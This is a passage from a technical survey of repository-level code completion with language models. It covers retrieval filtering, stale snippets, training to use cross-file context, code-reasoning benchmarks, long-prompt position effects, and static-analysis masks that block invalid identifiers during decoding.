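With the finished filter, two models from 2025 improved on RepoEval's line-completion task: GPT-5 rose from 66.51% to 70.37%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 68.23% to 71.09%. Evidence on how much misleading snippets hurt stronger models is mixed. CodeFilter raised DeepSeek-R1's score on API calls only from 54.88% to 55.03%, whereas Huo and colleagues report that their filter raised it from 51.61% to 58.96%. The baselines differ by about three points, so the two teams' setups must have differed.

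In about 8% of RepoEval cases, the new filter did worse than including every retrieved snippet. Sometimes it kept snippets when none were useful, and sometimes it missed a set that would have helped.

### Outdated code in the search results

An outdated search index can return an old version of the right function. Weng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*, using 17 functions from five popular Python projects. A change to the project had altered each function's arguments. The models had to write a short piece of code that called the function, without being told whether the retrieved version was old or current.

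| Retrieved version | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: correct | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B: old call | GPT-4.1-mini: correct | GPT-4.1-mini: old call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 17 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Old | 0 | 15 | 1 | 13 |

Retrieving outdated code barely changed the number of correct answers, because the models got almost nothing right without retrieval anyway, but it did change the kind of mistake they made. Without retrieval, the models wrote calls that matched neither version of the function, while models shown the old version usually wrote a call that would have worked before the change. In 22 of the 28 calls that fit the old version, the model left out an argument that the new version required. Programmers may find such a call harder to spot than an invented one, because the function exists and most of the arguments are right.

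When the prompt contained both the old and current versions, old calls fell to 4 of 17 for Qwen and 5 of 17 for GPT-4.1-mini. The order of the versions did not change these totals.

The test makes outdated code look more dangerous than it would often be in practice, because Weng and colleagues told the models to rely on the retrieved code and gave them little other information. In earlier trials, strong models often ignored misleading snippets when the task named the required version. The study also doesn't measure how often real indexes are out of date. Weng and colleagues selected cases that Qwen could solve with the current version, but the result was similar without that selection, with 15 outdated calls in 19 cases.

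Grep has no index to go out of date because it reads files directly from disk, but it misses unsaved changes. Tools that build a graph or index need to update it after each edit, or at least check that a snippet still matches its file before adding it to the prompt.

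## Whether models use the code they are shown

Putting `deck.py` in the prompt helps only if the model uses it. The retrieval experiments can't show how often that happens, because a completion may also be wrong if the search returned the wrong code. Researchers have studied this by supplying the right files themselves, or by retraining a model and leaving the search unchanged.

### A function the models did not call

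*Aligning LLMs to Fully Utilize the Cross-file Context in Repository-level Code Completion* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, with about 16,000 tokens of context, in which a Python function has to compute a hash, a number derived from a piece of data. The prompt contains the project's own hash function, `_hash_naive`, and the programmer's original line calls it. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B instead wrote the formula `data[i] * 31 ** i`, and aiXcoder-7B wrote `data[i] * i`. Both formulas would run but give different values from the project's hash function, and neither a compiler nor a type checker would report an error.

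In another example, a function has to return the location of a user's data. The prompt includes a similar function that builds its path from `constants.USER_FOLDER`. Instead of using this constant, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B made up a folder and aiXcoder-7B read the path from a system setting.

Li and colleagues measured how common such mistakes are by taking lines that call a function from another file and checking only whether the model called the same function as the programmer. aiXcoder-7B did so in 83.4% of Python cases, 86.5% of Java cases, and about 76% of cases in C++ and Go. In the remaining 14% to 24% of cases, it called the wrong function or none. Ignored context may not explain all of these errors, because some prompts may have lacked the right function.

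### Training on lines that need other files

Li and colleagues suspect that part of the cause is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge number of files. Most of those files are unrelated, and the next token usually depends on nearby text. A model could therefore learn to rely on nearby text and make little use of the rest.

Their remedy, CoLA, is a set of 132,000 completions from 2,000 projects, of which 120,000 are for training. Each answer either calls a function from another file or resembles code elsewhere in the project. The accompanying project code averages about 12,000 tokens. Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the correct code. It then writes ten completions for each prompt in the second half of the data, and up to three wrong ones become examples of what to avoid. For a prompt $x$, a correct completion $y^+$ and a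 wrong one $y^-$, the second stage minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy from the end of the first stage, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.9. If training doubles the probability of `draw()` and halves that of `deal()`, the bracketed term rises from 0 to $\log 4$ and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.25.

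The table gives exact-match rates for aiXcoder-7B and the retrained version, aiXcoder-7B-v2. The training data included no TypeScript or C#.

| Test | aiXcoder-7B | aiXcoder-7B-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA, Python calls to other files | 62.5% | 69.7% |
| CoLA, Python code similar to other files | 48.6% | 58.2% |
| CROSSCODEEVAL, Python | 31.22% | 40.52% |
| CROSSCODEEVAL, TypeScript | 46.96% | 55.96% |
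| CROSSCODEEVAL, C# | 46.32% | 55.88% |

The model called the right function in 94.4% of Python cases, up from 83.4%. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and Code Llama-7B improved by 12 to 13 points on the Python calls. Nearly all of the gain came from the first stage, which raised aiXcoder-7B's average on CoLA's test set from 60.4% to 67.3%. The second stage added 0.7 points.

### How far the gains support the hypothesis

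To check whether more training of any kind would help, Li and colleagues also trained aiXcoder-7B on the same number of tokens from the same projects using its original pretraining method. That version did slightly worse than the original model on most of CoLA's tests, so the choice of examples mattered. But this doesn't show that the examples taught the model to use other files. A test with those files removed is more informative about that.

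| Model | Current file only | With other files | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| aiXcoder-7B | 46.1% | 60.4% | 14.3 points |
| aiXcoder-7B-v2 | 53.1% | 68.0% | 14.9 points |

Retraining improved the model by 7.0 points without other files in the prompt and by 7.6 points with them, so other files helped the original and retrained models almost equally. The training seems mainly to have made the model better at this type of completion, perhaps by teaching it where to stop or what the missing code usually looks like. The model also improved from 43.2% to 51.8% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems that don't involve a project.

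The model may still have changed how it works despite the equal gains, since it may have solved different cases in the two tests. The large rise in correct function calls suggests better use of the prompt, but Li and colleagues don't report the same figure with the other files removed. Training only on calls to other files lowered the average score from 60.4% to 52.4%, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis because those examples most clearly require distant code. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The model may also have done badly on the longer answers in the test because it was trained only on single-line calls.

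In *On Pretraining for Project-Level Code Completion*, Sapronov and Glukhov (2025) tested the effect of pretraining more directly. They used OpenCoder-1.5B, which had a context window of 4,096 tokens and had not been trained on whole projects. Given prompts of up to 16,384 tokens, it got nothing right. OpenCoder marks a token's position by rotating its query and key, and it had not been trained on the rotations for positions beyond 4,096. Sapronov and Glukhov made the rotation increase more slowly with position and trained the model briefly, either on single files or on files combined with others from the same project. They then tested it on lines that use functions or classes from the project's other files.

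| Extra training | Current file only, up to 4K tokens | With other files, up to 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.0% |
| Single files | 25.9% | 45.2% |
| Files packed with nearby ones | 26.2% | 48.8% |

Most of the benefit came from training on single files, even though this gives a model no practice in using other files. Long files may teach some of the same skill, because code near the end often uses definitions from near the beginning. Packing related files together added only 3.6 points, and the results varied little across ten ways of choosing the files. The longer prompt may also have held more of the current file, so the table may overstate how much other files help.

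The premise that distant text rarely matters in ordinary training data has better support. *OctoLong* (Paul, Helm and colleagues, 2026) compared how well two small models predicted each token from the full text and from only the most recent few thousand tokens. A token counted as context-dependent if the full text made it at least seven times as likely as the recent text alone did. Only 1.8% of tokens in code from single repositories met this test, and 0.9% of tokens in books. The count misses tokens where distant text would have helped but the models failed to use it.

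Paul and colleagues then built texts with many more long-range links. Their program starts from a Python file and uses a language server to find the definition of each function and class the file calls, including those in installed libraries. It repeats this for the definitions it finds, up to ten steps away, and puts the most distant ones first. In these texts, 7.1% of tokens were context-dependent.

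Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters were trained on a mixture of about 50 billion tokens, 12% of which came from the linked texts. The 8-billion-parameter model correctly answered 65.2% of questions in LongCodeQA, a test about whole repositories, compared with 62.2% for a version trained without the linked texts. On RepoQA, where the model has to find a function from a description, the scores were 64.8% and 61.6%. The linked texts may not account for all of the improvement, because the rest of the training mixture also differed. For example, books made up 9.5% of the data for the model trained with the linked texts and 30% for the other version.

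Linked files thus added at most about three points in each experiment. Pretraining habits may explain why models ignore some context, but they probably don't explain most of CoLA's gain.

### Rewarding the right names

*Enhancing Repository-Level Code Completion with Reinforcement Learning in Real-World Scenarios* describes IntentCoder, a training method that rewards a model for using the right identifiers. For each prompt, the model writes six answers, each consisting of a brief note on what the programmer seems to want and then a line of code. The main part of the reward is

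$$(1 + R_I)\,R_c,$$

where $R_c$ is the line's edit similarity to the correct one, from 0 to 1, and $R_I$ measures how well the two sets of identifiers agree. Training strengthens the answers that score above the average of their group.

Suppose the correct line is `card = self.deck.draw()`. A model that writes `deal` instead of `draw` gets two of the 23 characters wrong, so $R_c$ is about 0.91. Three of its four identifiers are right, so $R_I$ is 0.75 and the reward is 1.60. A model that writes `draw(2)` gets all the identifiers right and receives 1.92, while the correct line receives 2. Edit similarity alone would separate the two wrong answers by only 0.05.

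The next table shows exact match on RepoBench for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B after different kinds of training on similar examples.

| Training | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.80% | 19.97% |
| Predicting the correct line | 37.43% | 31.53% |
| CoLA's two-stage method | 38.80% | 33.00% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for exact match | 37.50% | 35.13% |
| IntentCoder | 42.47% | 35.93% |

IntentCoder scored highest in both languages, but training on the task alone produced about 70% of the gain. Removing the identifier reward lowered the Python score by only 1.3 points. The improvement carried over to CROSSCODEEVAL's Java examples, where exact match rose from 15.71% to 26.79% with the better of two search methods.

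The paper also counts lines that the model completed correctly from the current file but got wrong when shown code from other files. From the current file alone, the untrained Qwen model completed 631 of 3,000 Java lines correctly. With code from other files added, it corrected 301 lines it had missed but got 128 of the original 631 wrong, about a fifth. Given the same added code, IntentCoder missed 58 of the 631 and got 701 others right. Because IntentCoder was trained and the Qwen model was not, the difference reflects both better use of other files and better completion in general. IntentCoder also improved on lines that use no code from other files.

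The prompts in the main test had at most 2,048 tokens, so the results don't show whether the method helps a model find a definition in a long prompt. But the method would suit inline completion, since the note averaged 20 tokens and added less than 25 milliseconds.

### Predicting what code will do

A model can pick the right function and still misjudge what it does, as in the card game's faulty check for `None`. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RepoReasoner*, tested this kind of reasoning by asking models to predict the results of existing code. They built the questions from the automated tests of Python projects, mostly scientific ones:

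1. Run a project's tests in an isolated environment. Only 15 of 100 projects passed all their tests and produced usable records, and 14 supplied the final questions.
2. Record every function call during each test, including which file made the call and which file contained the function.
3. Find a line in the test that compares the result of some code with an expected value, and hide that value.
4. Ask the model to fill it in.

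In the card game, a test might use a 52-card deck, play two turns, and then check that `game.deck.remaining()` equals a hidden number. In a real question from a climate modelling library, the test creates a surface with 90 latitudes and 180 longitudes, and the model has to give the shape of its temperature data. The answer is `(90, 180, 1)`, and the model has to follow definitions through other files to find the third number.

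The tests pass, so the hidden value is known to be correct. The record of calls lists the files that the program ran, so Wang and colleagues could put exactly those files in the prompt, which removes most of the uncertainty about missing context. For comparison, they also chose files with an ordinary BM25 search. The table shows the share of 858 questions that each model answered correctly in a single attempt.

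| Model | Right files | Right files, rewritten tests | Search, 10K tokens | Search, 30K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 50.8% | 42.0% | 36.0% | 40.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 46.8% | 43.8% | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B | 51.9% | 45.9% | 40.4% | 37.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.7% | 56.3% | 50.7% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.4% | 58.4% | 53.9% | 52.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.6% | 58.8% | 54.1% | 55.0% |
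| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.1% | 65.0% | 58.5% | 58.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 failed on 41.5% of the questions with a 10,000-token search and on 30.9% when given the right files, so missing context accounts for about a quarter of its failures here. Most of the rest look like reasoning failures. But the 10,000-token limit may have cut off needed code where a test ran through large files, and some answers were right in substance but had the wrong form, such as `abc` without the quotation marks Python requires.

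Wang and colleagues examined 200 failures by hand. Depending on the model, 50% to 83% were wrong values, and the rest were formatting errors or answers that named a variable or part of an object instead of the full result. If that range holds for DeepSeek-R1 when it is given the right files, it got the value wrong in roughly 15% to 26% of all questions. In one case, a model answered with a variable that the program creates only after the line in question. DeepSeek-R1 answered 80.3% of the questions correctly at least once in five attempts.

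Every model did worse on the rewritten tests, by 3 to 9 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had partly memorised the originals. But the rewritten tests may also be harder, because the program that rewrote them was instructed to make them more complex, with edge cases and different types of data. In the paper's example, the new version passes invalid settings to a function, which makes the code behave differently. The results with searched files also fit memorisation poorly. A memorised answer should help at least as much when the prompt lacks some of the code, so the drop should be at least as large. With a 10,000-token search, it was at most 2.5 points, and one model improved slightly.

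### Listing the files a program runs

In the other RepoReasoner task, the model has to list the files a test runs through, in order. It receives the test and a 20,000-token pool of project files, some of them irrelevant. Precision is the share of listed files that are correct, and recall is the share of correct files that are listed. If a test runs through six files and the model lists two of them and no others, its precision is 100% and its recall is 33%.

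Most of the larger models behaved similarly. When half of the pool was relevant, DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 82.1% and a recall of 37.3%, and GPT-4.1 mini had 81.4% and 31.8%. No model in this setting gave the exact sequence in more than 18.6% of cases. When the pool contained only relevant files, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a recall of 55.8% and the exact sequence in 21.3% of cases.

Wang and colleagues think that models find the files a test imports directly but miss what those files use in turn. These models should have enough layers to follow a few such links, so any such failure probably comes from what they learned. But recall may be low simply because the pool left out some of the files that the test ran, which the models could then hardly have named. The paper describes the pool in one place as containing all of these files and in another as containing a subset. Models may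 also leave out files that ran only incidentally, such as those that set up a package.

The output questions are more informative for code completion, because a programmer who accepts a line needs it to do the right thing and seldom needs a full list of the files it draws on.

### Longer prompts

Tripling the amount of retrieved code in RepoReasoner made little difference. Qwen-2.5-14B gained 4.3 points and Qwen-2.5-Coder-14B lost 2.6, while DeepSeek-R1's score hardly changed. A longer prompt is more likely to contain the needed file, but it also contains more code that the model has to ignore. With 858 questions, changes of a point or two could be due to chance.

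"Hierarchical Context Pruning" (Zhang et al., 2024) tested how much code from other files a tool can leave out, using small versions of DeepSeek-Coder, StarCoder2 and CodeGemma on CROSSCODEEVAL. Removing the other files' code outside functions and classes raised exact match for all six models, by 0.4 to 3 points. Removing the function bodies as well lowered it for five of them, by 0.7 to 3.2 points. The best results came from keeping the function bodies in directly imported files and those of a few functions similar to the code around the cursor. CodeGemma-7B reached 42.6% when the prompt kept the ten most similar functions in full, and 39.2% when it kept none of them.

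DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B was the only model that did worse with whole project files in the prompt. Its score rose to 14.3% when the prompt kept only a tenth of the functions, five of them in full, but that was still below the 16.7% it scored with no other files.

Newer models cope with far longer prompts. In *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models*, Maharaj, Menon and colleagues (2026) asked models 114 questions about four large Java projects and varied the amount of code in the prompt. The models answered once with four options and once in their own words, with another model judging the answers. The table gives the results without options, which are closer to code completion because the model has to produce the answer itself.

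| Model | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 78.1% | too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.9% | 70.2% | 69.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70.2% | 57.9% | too long |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.0% | 73.7% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 55.3% | too long |

Gemini 2.5 Flash lost less than three points when the prompt grew to 32 times its original length, while Mistral Small lost 12 points by 128,000 tokens. Removing the multiple-choice options often lowered scores more than adding code did. On Python questions with 32,000 tokens of code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 80.5% with the options to 42.5% without them. Some of that drop is unavoidable because guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, but the models may also have matched words in the options to words in the code.

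### Where the needed code sits

Maharaj and colleagues also inserted the relevant snippet at the start, middle or end of a prompt full of other code. Their tests included COBOL, an old language that many banks and government agencies still use. These are the results at 128,000 tokens, again without options.

| Model and language | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, Java | 52.6% | 58.8% | 64.0% |
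| Llama 3.1 405B, COBOL | 40.0% | 46.7% | 60.0% |
| Granite 4 8B, Java | 39.5% | 53.5% | 64.0% |
| Granite 4 8B, COBOL | 20.0% | 32.0% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, Java | 62.3% | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, COBOL | 69.3% | 65.3% | 70.7% |

Two of the models used the snippet much better when it came last, as one would expect if they favour nearby text. For Llama in Java, this bias grew with length, from a gap between start and end of only 3.5 points at 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-30B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, did almost equally well wherever the snippet was. One such model isn't enough to attribute this to the reasoning, but it shows that the bias isn't inevitable.

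For models with this bias, a completion tool should put the most relevant code just before the current file, as RepoCoder does. However, prefix caching then saves less computation.

The position test included none of the leading commercial models, and recent results suggest that these models have largely overcome their difficulty finding text in long prompts. According to the software developer Simon Willison, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on OpenAI's eight-needle test at 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% at up to a million tokens. The test appears to be a harder version of a two-needle test in which a model has to reproduce a particular passage from a long conversation that also contains similar passages. Paul and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.9% on the two-needle version with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens.

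A model that does this well is unlikely to miss `def draw(self):` because of its position in the prompt. The test doesn't measure whether a model understands what code does, so it doesn't affect RepoReasoner's main finding. That finding may still be out of date, since DeepSeek-R1 came out in January 2025. OpenAI has already replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, and there seem to be no published RepoReasoner scores for either model.

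## What static analysis adds while code is being generated

A completion tool can keep a model from writing `deal()` even if the model never received `deck.py` or doesn't use it. As the model generates code, the tool queries a language server for the names that are valid after `self.deck.` and blocks all others. Agrawal and colleagues call this monitor-guided decoding.

### Blocking names that don't exist

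The monitor is a small program that connects the language model to the language server. It works like this:

1. When the code so far ends with an object and a dot, the monitor asks the language server for the members of that object's class.
2. Before the model picks its next token, the monitor blocks every token that doesn't fit the start of one of those names.
3. After the model picks a token, the monitor drops the names that no longer fit and removes the part already written from the rest.
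4. When the name is complete and the model writes a symbol such as `(`, the monitor goes back to waiting for a dot.

The model gives each possible next token $t$ a score $\ell_t$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The monitor adds a mask $m_t$, which is 1 for allowed tokens and 0 for blocked ones:

$$P(t) = \frac{m_t\, e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_u m_u\, e^{\ell_u}}.$$

Suppose the language server returns `draw`, `remaining` and `shuffle` for the card game, and the model's vocabulary splits `draw` into `dr` and `aw`. The table below uses invented scores and leaves out all other tokens.

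| Next token | Score | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `deal` | 3.0 | 46% | 0% |
| `pop` | 2.5 | 28% | 0% |
| `dr` | 2.0 | 17% | 67% |
| `sh` | 1.0 | 6% | 24% |
| `rem` | 0.0 | 2% | 9% |

If the model picks `dr`, the monitor rules out `remaining` and `shuffle` and shortens `draw` to `aw`. Without the mask, the model might score `op` at 1.5 and `aw` at 1.0, giving a 62% probability of `op`, which would make `drop`. The mask blocks `op`, so the model writes `aw`. The next token then has to start with a symbol that can't be part of a name, which rules out `draw_card`. Once the model writes `(`, the monitor stops masking tokens until the next dot.

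None of this requires retraining the model.

### Valid names and intended names

Agrawal and colleagues tested the monitor on 100 Java projects published after the models' training data ended. They took 1,420 methods of at least seven lines and cut each one off at up to ten different dots, which gave 10,538 prompts. For each prompt, a model generated the rest of the method six times.

In the table, the compilation score is the percentage of prompts for which at least one of the six attempts compiled. The name score is the percentage of the original identifiers that the best of the six attempts reproduced in order before its first mismatch. SantaCoder has 1.1 billion parameters and text-davinci-003 has 175 billion.

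| Model and help | Compilation score | Name score |
|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 59.97 | 38.14 |
| SantaCoder, class definitions in the prompt | 64.57 | 39.67 |
| SantaCoder, code after the cursor | 68.23 | 42.22 |
| SantaCoder, monitor | 73.03 | 40.69 |
| SantaCoder, code after the cursor and monitor | 80.19 | 44.50 |
| text-davinci-003 | 62.66 | 44.97 |
| text-davinci-003, monitor | 74.26 | 47.33 |

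The monitor removed about a third of SantaCoder's compilation failures, putting it well ahead of the much larger text-davinci-003 on compilation. But SantaCoder's name score rose by only 2.6 points and stayed below the larger model's. The monitor blocks invented names such as `deal()`, but it still allows valid names that the programmer didn't want, such as `remaining()`. The name score also exaggerates the difference somewhat, because one unexpected name early in a method makes all the later ones count as wrong.

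Compared with the monitor, the code after the cursor improved the name score more and the compilation score less, presumably because later code often gives clues to what the programmer wants.

In one test case, SantaCoder matched the original code only when it had both the monitor and the code after the cursor. With the monitor alone, it wrote code that compiled but didn't use the exception class that the project defines for failed connections. With only the code after the cursor, it handled the exception correctly but called a nonexistent method, `getQueueName`.

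The monitor helped most with long names. When the next name took four or more tokens on average, models got it right on 21% to 28% more prompts than without the monitor. Such names are often specific to one project.

Even with the monitor, 27% of SantaCoder's prompts produced no completion that compiled. One reason is that the monitor checks only names after a dot. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, the monitor led the model to the correct method, `withIpPort`, but the model passed only one argument when the method needs two. A second monitor that counted arguments fixed this.

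Other monitors cover class names after `new`, the named values allowed in a `switch` statement, and the order of calls. In one Rust example, the model called `stop()` on a media player that had already stopped. With the monitor, it called `reset()`, the only call allowed at that point. These monitors were tested on only ten short examples, so it is unclear how often they would help in ordinary code.

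### Code that exists only after a build

A text search can't find the definitions of methods that Lombok adds when a project is built, such as `getPort` for a field called `port`. If no code calls the method yet, the search can't find an example call either.

Agrawal and colleagues used Eclipse's language server for Java, which takes account of code that Lombok and Protocol Buffers generate, so it can include `getPort` in the list of valid members. The server also analyses a project's libraries, whose source code may not be in the repository. None of the analysed code takes up space in the prompt.

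The same approach works for other names that a tool can look up. *PackMonitor* (2026) applies it to software package names, which models also sometimes invent.

### Checking types as well as names

A model can choose a name that exists but has the wrong type. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a TypeScript program has reached `parseInt(num`. `parseInt` needs text, but `num` is a number. CodeLlama-34B continued with `, 10)`, which doesn't compile.

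An ordinary type checker can't prevent this, because it works only on complete programs. The partial code may still turn out to be correct, since `num` may be the start of a longer expression that produces text. Mündler and colleagues therefore built a checker that determines whether a partial program can still become a valid one.

After `parseInt(num`, the checker looks for a way to get from a number to the string that `parseInt` needs. It goes through the operations a number allows and the type each one produces. The member `toString` is a function that returns a string, so the checker allows `.toString()`. It blocks `, 10)`, which would leave the argument as a number. The checker stops searching before types become very complicated, so it sometimes rejects valid code.

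Mündler and colleagues tested this on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, a similar set of short problems, with six models of 2 to 34 billion parameters. Of the roughly 6,100 solutions the models wrote from scratch, the number that failed to compile fell from 540 to 211. On average, 94% of the compilation errors had been type errors, so checking only syntax would have helped little.

The share of solutions that passed the tests rose much less, by an average of 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5-32B on HumanEval, it went from 79.6% to 81.8%. Most solutions already compiled, and making the others compile didn't always make them correct. When the models had to repair programs that didn't compile, the pass rate rose by 37% in relative terms.

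Each of these problems fits in a single file, so the results don't show how well the method handles code from other files. In principle, the checker could get the types of imported functions from a language server, but it would also have to support far more of TypeScript than it does now.

### Putting types in the prompt

Static analysis can also tell the model what kind of value belongs at the cursor. Blinn, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Statically Contextualizing Large Language Models with Typed Holes*, do this with typed holes, which are gaps in a program whose expected type the language server can work out. In a version of the card game that declares its types, a hole might look like this:

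```
def play_turn(self) -> Card:
    return ??
```

The expected type is `Card`. The language server finds the definition of `Card`, then the definitions of any types it mentions, and so on. It also adds the headers (names and types) of up to ten functions that can help produce the expected type. A header such as `draw: Deck -> Card` fits, but `remaining: Deck -> Int` doesn't. The expected type can therefore rule out a method that a list of valid members would include.

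Most of the experiments used Hazel, a research language that can analyse a program at any point during editing. Blinn and colleagues wrote five small applications, including a to-do list and a program for painting with emoji. In each, a model had to write the function that updates the application after a user acts. The types this function needed were in other files. Every application had 10 to 15 tests, and each model had 20 attempts per setting. The table gives the average share of tests passed.

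| Added to the prompt | GPT-4, Hazel | StarCoder2-15B, Hazel | GPT-4, TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Type definitions | 12% | 15% | 53% |
| Type definitions and function headers | 48% | 23% | 73% |
| Results of a vector search | 10% | 2% | 15% |
| The application's other code | 54% | 33% | 70% |

Function headers alone did not improve GPT-4's score, because the model still had to guess how the application stored its data. Headers and type definitions together quadrupled its score in Hazel. Headers could also mislead StarCoder2, whose score on the to-do list task fell from 15% to 5% because it used functions that had a suitable type but were irrelevant.

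The test was particularly hard for the vector search because Blinn and colleagues put all five applications into one project, so several types were called `Model` and `Action`. For every application, the search returned the same piece of the to-do list, probably because it contained the word `Model` twice. GPT-4 then often wrote a to-do list, or a mix of the to-do list and the intended program. A language server avoids this confusion because it follows each name to its definition. But real projects may contain fewer name clashes, and splitting the code up better might have prevented the problem here.

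Including all of the application's other code worked about as well as selecting types and headers. This is weak evidence about larger projects, because the code averaged only 1,370 characters, compared with 890 for the selected types and headers. The TypeScript result also depended on headers that Blinn and colleagues chose by hand, following the rules they had used in Hazel, because TypeScript's language server couldn't list the available functions.

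They also returned any errors the language server found to GPT-4, which could correct its code up to twice. When the prompt included types and headers, these corrections raised the scores to 76% in Hazel and 80% in TypeScript. The average time in Hazel rose from 11 to 18 seconds.

### Before, during or after generation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *STALL+*, compared several uses of static analysis on the same completions. They used the Python and Java parts of CROSSCODEEVAL and three models with about 7 billion parameters. The analysis could help at three points:

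- Before generation, the prompt included either the classes and function headers from imported files or a plain list of the names valid at the cursor.
- During generation, a mask blocked invalid names.
- After generation, a checker went through the model's three most probable completions and returned the first one without errors.

The table gives exact match for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, along with the total time per completion in Python.

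| Use of static analysis | Python | Java | Time, Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.02% | 26.70% | 1.1 s |
| Imported files in the prompt | 27.80% | 44.24% | 1.7 s |
| List of valid names in the prompt | 24.84% | 38.65% | 1.5 s |
| Mask | 16.02% | 33.11% | 5.7 s |
| Check afterwards | 11.54% | 30.36% | 9.8 s |
| Imported files and mask | 28.01% | 46.46% | 5.5 s |
| Imported files and check afterwards | 28.74% | 45.93% | 10.5 s |

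The list in the prompt worked considerably better than the mask, although the two use much the same information. A mask removes invalid names but doesn't help the model choose the right one from those that remain. In one case, the model gave the correct method, `strip`, a probability of only 6%. It gave a higher probability to `normalize`, which was also valid, so the mask changed nothing. Liu and colleagues think the model is more likely to use the available names if it reads them in advance.

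The imported files worked better still, perhaps because function headers show both that a name exists and how to use it. In another example, a text search found similar code that created a `RabbitClient` object, and the model copied its arguments, but the current program needed a different third argument. The model got it right when the prompt included the header of the class's constructor.

Checking afterwards helped least because it can only choose among completions the model has already written. If all three contain `deal()`, a checker can't replace it with `draw()`.

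Combining retrieval and analysis gave the highest scores in the study. With similar code, imported files and a final check, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B reached 34.67% in Python and 52.05% in Java, but a Python completion took 12.8 seconds. For tools that have to respond quickly, Liu and colleagues recommend keeping the similar code and imported files but dropping the check, which reduced the time to 2.7 seconds.

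### Speed and setup

Masking has slowed generation in these experiments. Agrawal and colleagues compared 161 completions of equal length from CodeGen-6B and found that the monitor raised the average time from 22.6 to 41.3 seconds, an increase of 83%. These completions were long, at up to 512 tokens, and the researchers had not tried to make the monitor fast. A single line has fewer dots to trigger the monitor, and the analysis can take only a few milliseconds, as it does in Pharo.

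How a tool applies the check greatly affects generation time. Mündler and colleagues let the model pick a token, checked only that token, and had the model pick again if it was invalid. With Gemma 2 2B, the first pick was valid 99.4% of the time. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP. When they checked every token in the vocabulary before each pick, none of the problems finished within five minutes.

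A mask also requires access to the model's token scores, which most commercial services don't fully provide. The companies that run the models could add such checks, as some already have for JSON, a common data format. Adding types to the prompt works with any model.

Detailed analysis often needs a project that builds. Agrawal and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular new Java projects on GitHub and could download 731. After they removed projects that failed to build or lacked a suitable licence, 302 were left, and the language server started on only 100 of them. The test projects may therefore have been unusually well organised.

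This is less of a problem for someone editing their own project, who usually already has its libraries installed and a language server running. It matters more for a tool that has just downloaded an unfamiliar project. A project can also stop building halfway through a change, which is why Hazel inserts holes around errors and keeps analysing the rest.

### Python and other dynamic languages

When the model had the imported files in its prompt, the mask helped less in Python than in Java, raising DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's score by 0.2 points compared with 2.2. When the prompt contained the list of valid names instead, the mask lowered the Python score slightly, from 24.84% to 24.51%.

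Liu and colleagues found several causes for the Python failures. One program read its settings from the command line, so the analyser couldn't detect `args.rand_seed`, and the model wrote `args.dict["rand_seed"]`. In another, the model began a piece of formatted text with the letter `f`, which the analyser treated as the start of a name, and the completion became `frozenset`. Python also allows expressions such as `[f(i) for i in items]`, where `i` appears before the code that defines it. When the model reached the first `i`, the analyser didn't yet recognise it as a valid name.

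Some of these failures wouldn't occur with a monitor that acts only after the model writes a dot, as Agrawal and colleagues' does. A tool could also apply the mask only when the model's confidence is low, which is close to what Liu and colleagues suggest. But putting the analysis in the prompt avoids much of the problem, because a faulty list there doesn't restrict what the model can write. Adding imported files to the prompt improved DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's score about as much in Python (18.8 points) as in Java (17.5 points).

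### When a mask blocks good code

Even a mask based on a perfect list changes the relative probabilities of the valid names. In the card game, `dr` had a probability of 17% before the mask, but most of that was for `drop`. If `sh` and `rem` always lead to `shuffle` and `remaining`, the model gave the three valid names probabilities of 6.4% for `draw`, 6.3% for `shuffle` and 2.3% for `remaining`. Dividing each by their sum gives `draw` 43%, but the mask gives it 67% because `draw` also receives the probability that belonged to `drop`. This favours the right answer here, but it could just as easily favour a wrong one.

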